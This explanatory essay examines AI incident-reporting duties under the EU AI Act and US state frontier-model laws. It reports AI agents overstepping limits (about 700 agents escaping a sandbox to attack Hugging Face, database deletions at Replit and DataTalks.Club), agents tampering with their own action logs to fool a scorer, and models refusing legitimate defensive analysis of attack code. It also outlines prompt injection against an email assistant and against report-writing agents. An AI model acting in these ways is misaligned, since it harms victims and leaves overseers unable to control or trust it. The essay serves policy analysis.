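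Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the main requirements for high-risk systems start. Amendments to the Act postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have separate safety rules, such as medical devices.

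The EU duty applies only when someone has suffered a kind of harm that the act recognises. A company could therefore learn that a flaw like EchoLeak lets strangers read its customers' mail and have nothing to report under this article. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The EU's code of practice for such models explains how to do this and acknowledges that nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterwards. This is a good reason to decide in advance what an agent should log.

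Three US states have passed laws about "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

| State | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Already in force |
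| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably 1 January 2027 |

Law firms disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to place its start in 2028, while Wilson Sonsini expects most of the law's provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports the earlier date, because it sets a 2028 date for the safety framework and outside audits but not for incident reports.

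All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
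- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deletions at Replit and DataTalks.Club are far from meeting this definition. These laws also require only the developer of the model to report incidents, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't have to report anything under them.

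A report of a qualifying incident can be very short. In Illinois, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A report that meets these requirements could leave nearly all of the 17 proposed fields blank. Members of the public can report incidents too, and in California a large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

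A short reporting deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident. Going by the dates in The Straits Times, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip, and another nine to tell them. The tip was far too minor to fall under these laws, but even if a 72-hour rule had applied, it could have shortened the 81-day delay by only about six days.

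Large developers must also send California a quarterly summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement covers models that customers never see, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The summaries are only as informative as the assessments, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that rules of this kind can reward companies for assessing less if the rules set no minimum standard.

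### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident "would not have triggered reporting" under any of the three states' laws, but he gave no legal argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* makes the same claim about California, citing Politico.

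The New York and Illinois duties did not apply in July 2026 because neither had started. Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the shared definition that month and found it "far from clear" whether the definition would exclude it. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars, so the attack could qualify only under the definition's fourth situation, which requires all three of its conditions to hold.

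The first condition is that the agents used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. There was little public evidence of this in July but more by late August, and METR told Fortune that the agents' work had included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A regulator would have to decide whether deceiving a scorer meets this condition.

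The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against set targets, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which is far short of a disaster that kills dozens of people. But the laws list cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen. About 700 agents did both. Someone would still have to show that this made a disaster on the required scale materially more likely.

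Bailey's claim is therefore too definite. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report, though a regulator could reasonably have disagreed. Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition is a poor trigger for reporting, because a company may need a full investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would base the duty on whether an event is unexpected, shows dangerous abilities or reveals a security failure. The Hugging Face attack met all three criteria, and OpenAI would have known that on the first day.

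In this case the gap in the law did little damage. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection, and later published far more than any of the states would have required. But a company that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, so lawmakers can't count on other companies to do the same.

The incident has already changed California's AI politics. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered it. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked for the current law to be strengthened. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment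 for International Peace, listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

### How much should a report reveal?

Publishing a complete incident report can expose private data. Suppose an attacker gets the email assistant to forward a contract. A complete report would include the contract, Amy's messages, and authentication tokens that could let a reader into the mailbox. An investigator may need all of this, but the public doesn't. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the information it should release, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and for courts.

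They also describe ways to abuse the reporting system. An attacker could break into a company that must report incidents just to force its secrets into the open, or design an attack that the standard fields don't reveal. If companies use agents to write their reports, hostile text in the evidence could hijack those agents too.

The state laws strongly protect companies against such risks. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. New York will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. California's yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Few companies train models large enough to fall under these laws, so a yearly total may be either too vague to be very informative or specific enough to identify the company.

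The New York and Illinois agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, which would help if the two agencies lack the expertise to act on the reports themselves. But outsiders were useful after the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena collected questions that researchers asked in public within days, including how OpenAI had detected the attack, whether it had missed earlier signs, and what prompts the agents had received. OpenAI's August report answered the first two but, by Forlini's account, not the third.

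Withholding technical details can also hurt defenders. Bailey reports that Hugging Face tried to use models from Anthropic and OpenAI to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The company used a Chinese model on its own computers instead. A rule that kept all attack details secret would cause the same problem on a larger scale, since other potential victims need to know what to look for.

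Aviation offers a partial model. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and protect people who report incidents from being punished for honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that a system can require reports and still treat the people who make them fairly. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears about exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting.

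Publishing the exact text of an injection could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold it at least until the vendor has fixed the product. That risk is a much weaker reason to keep accidents secret. Alexey Grigorev's account of losing the DataTalks.Club platform contained almost nothing criminals could use, but it showed other people that a single command could delete their database and its backups together.
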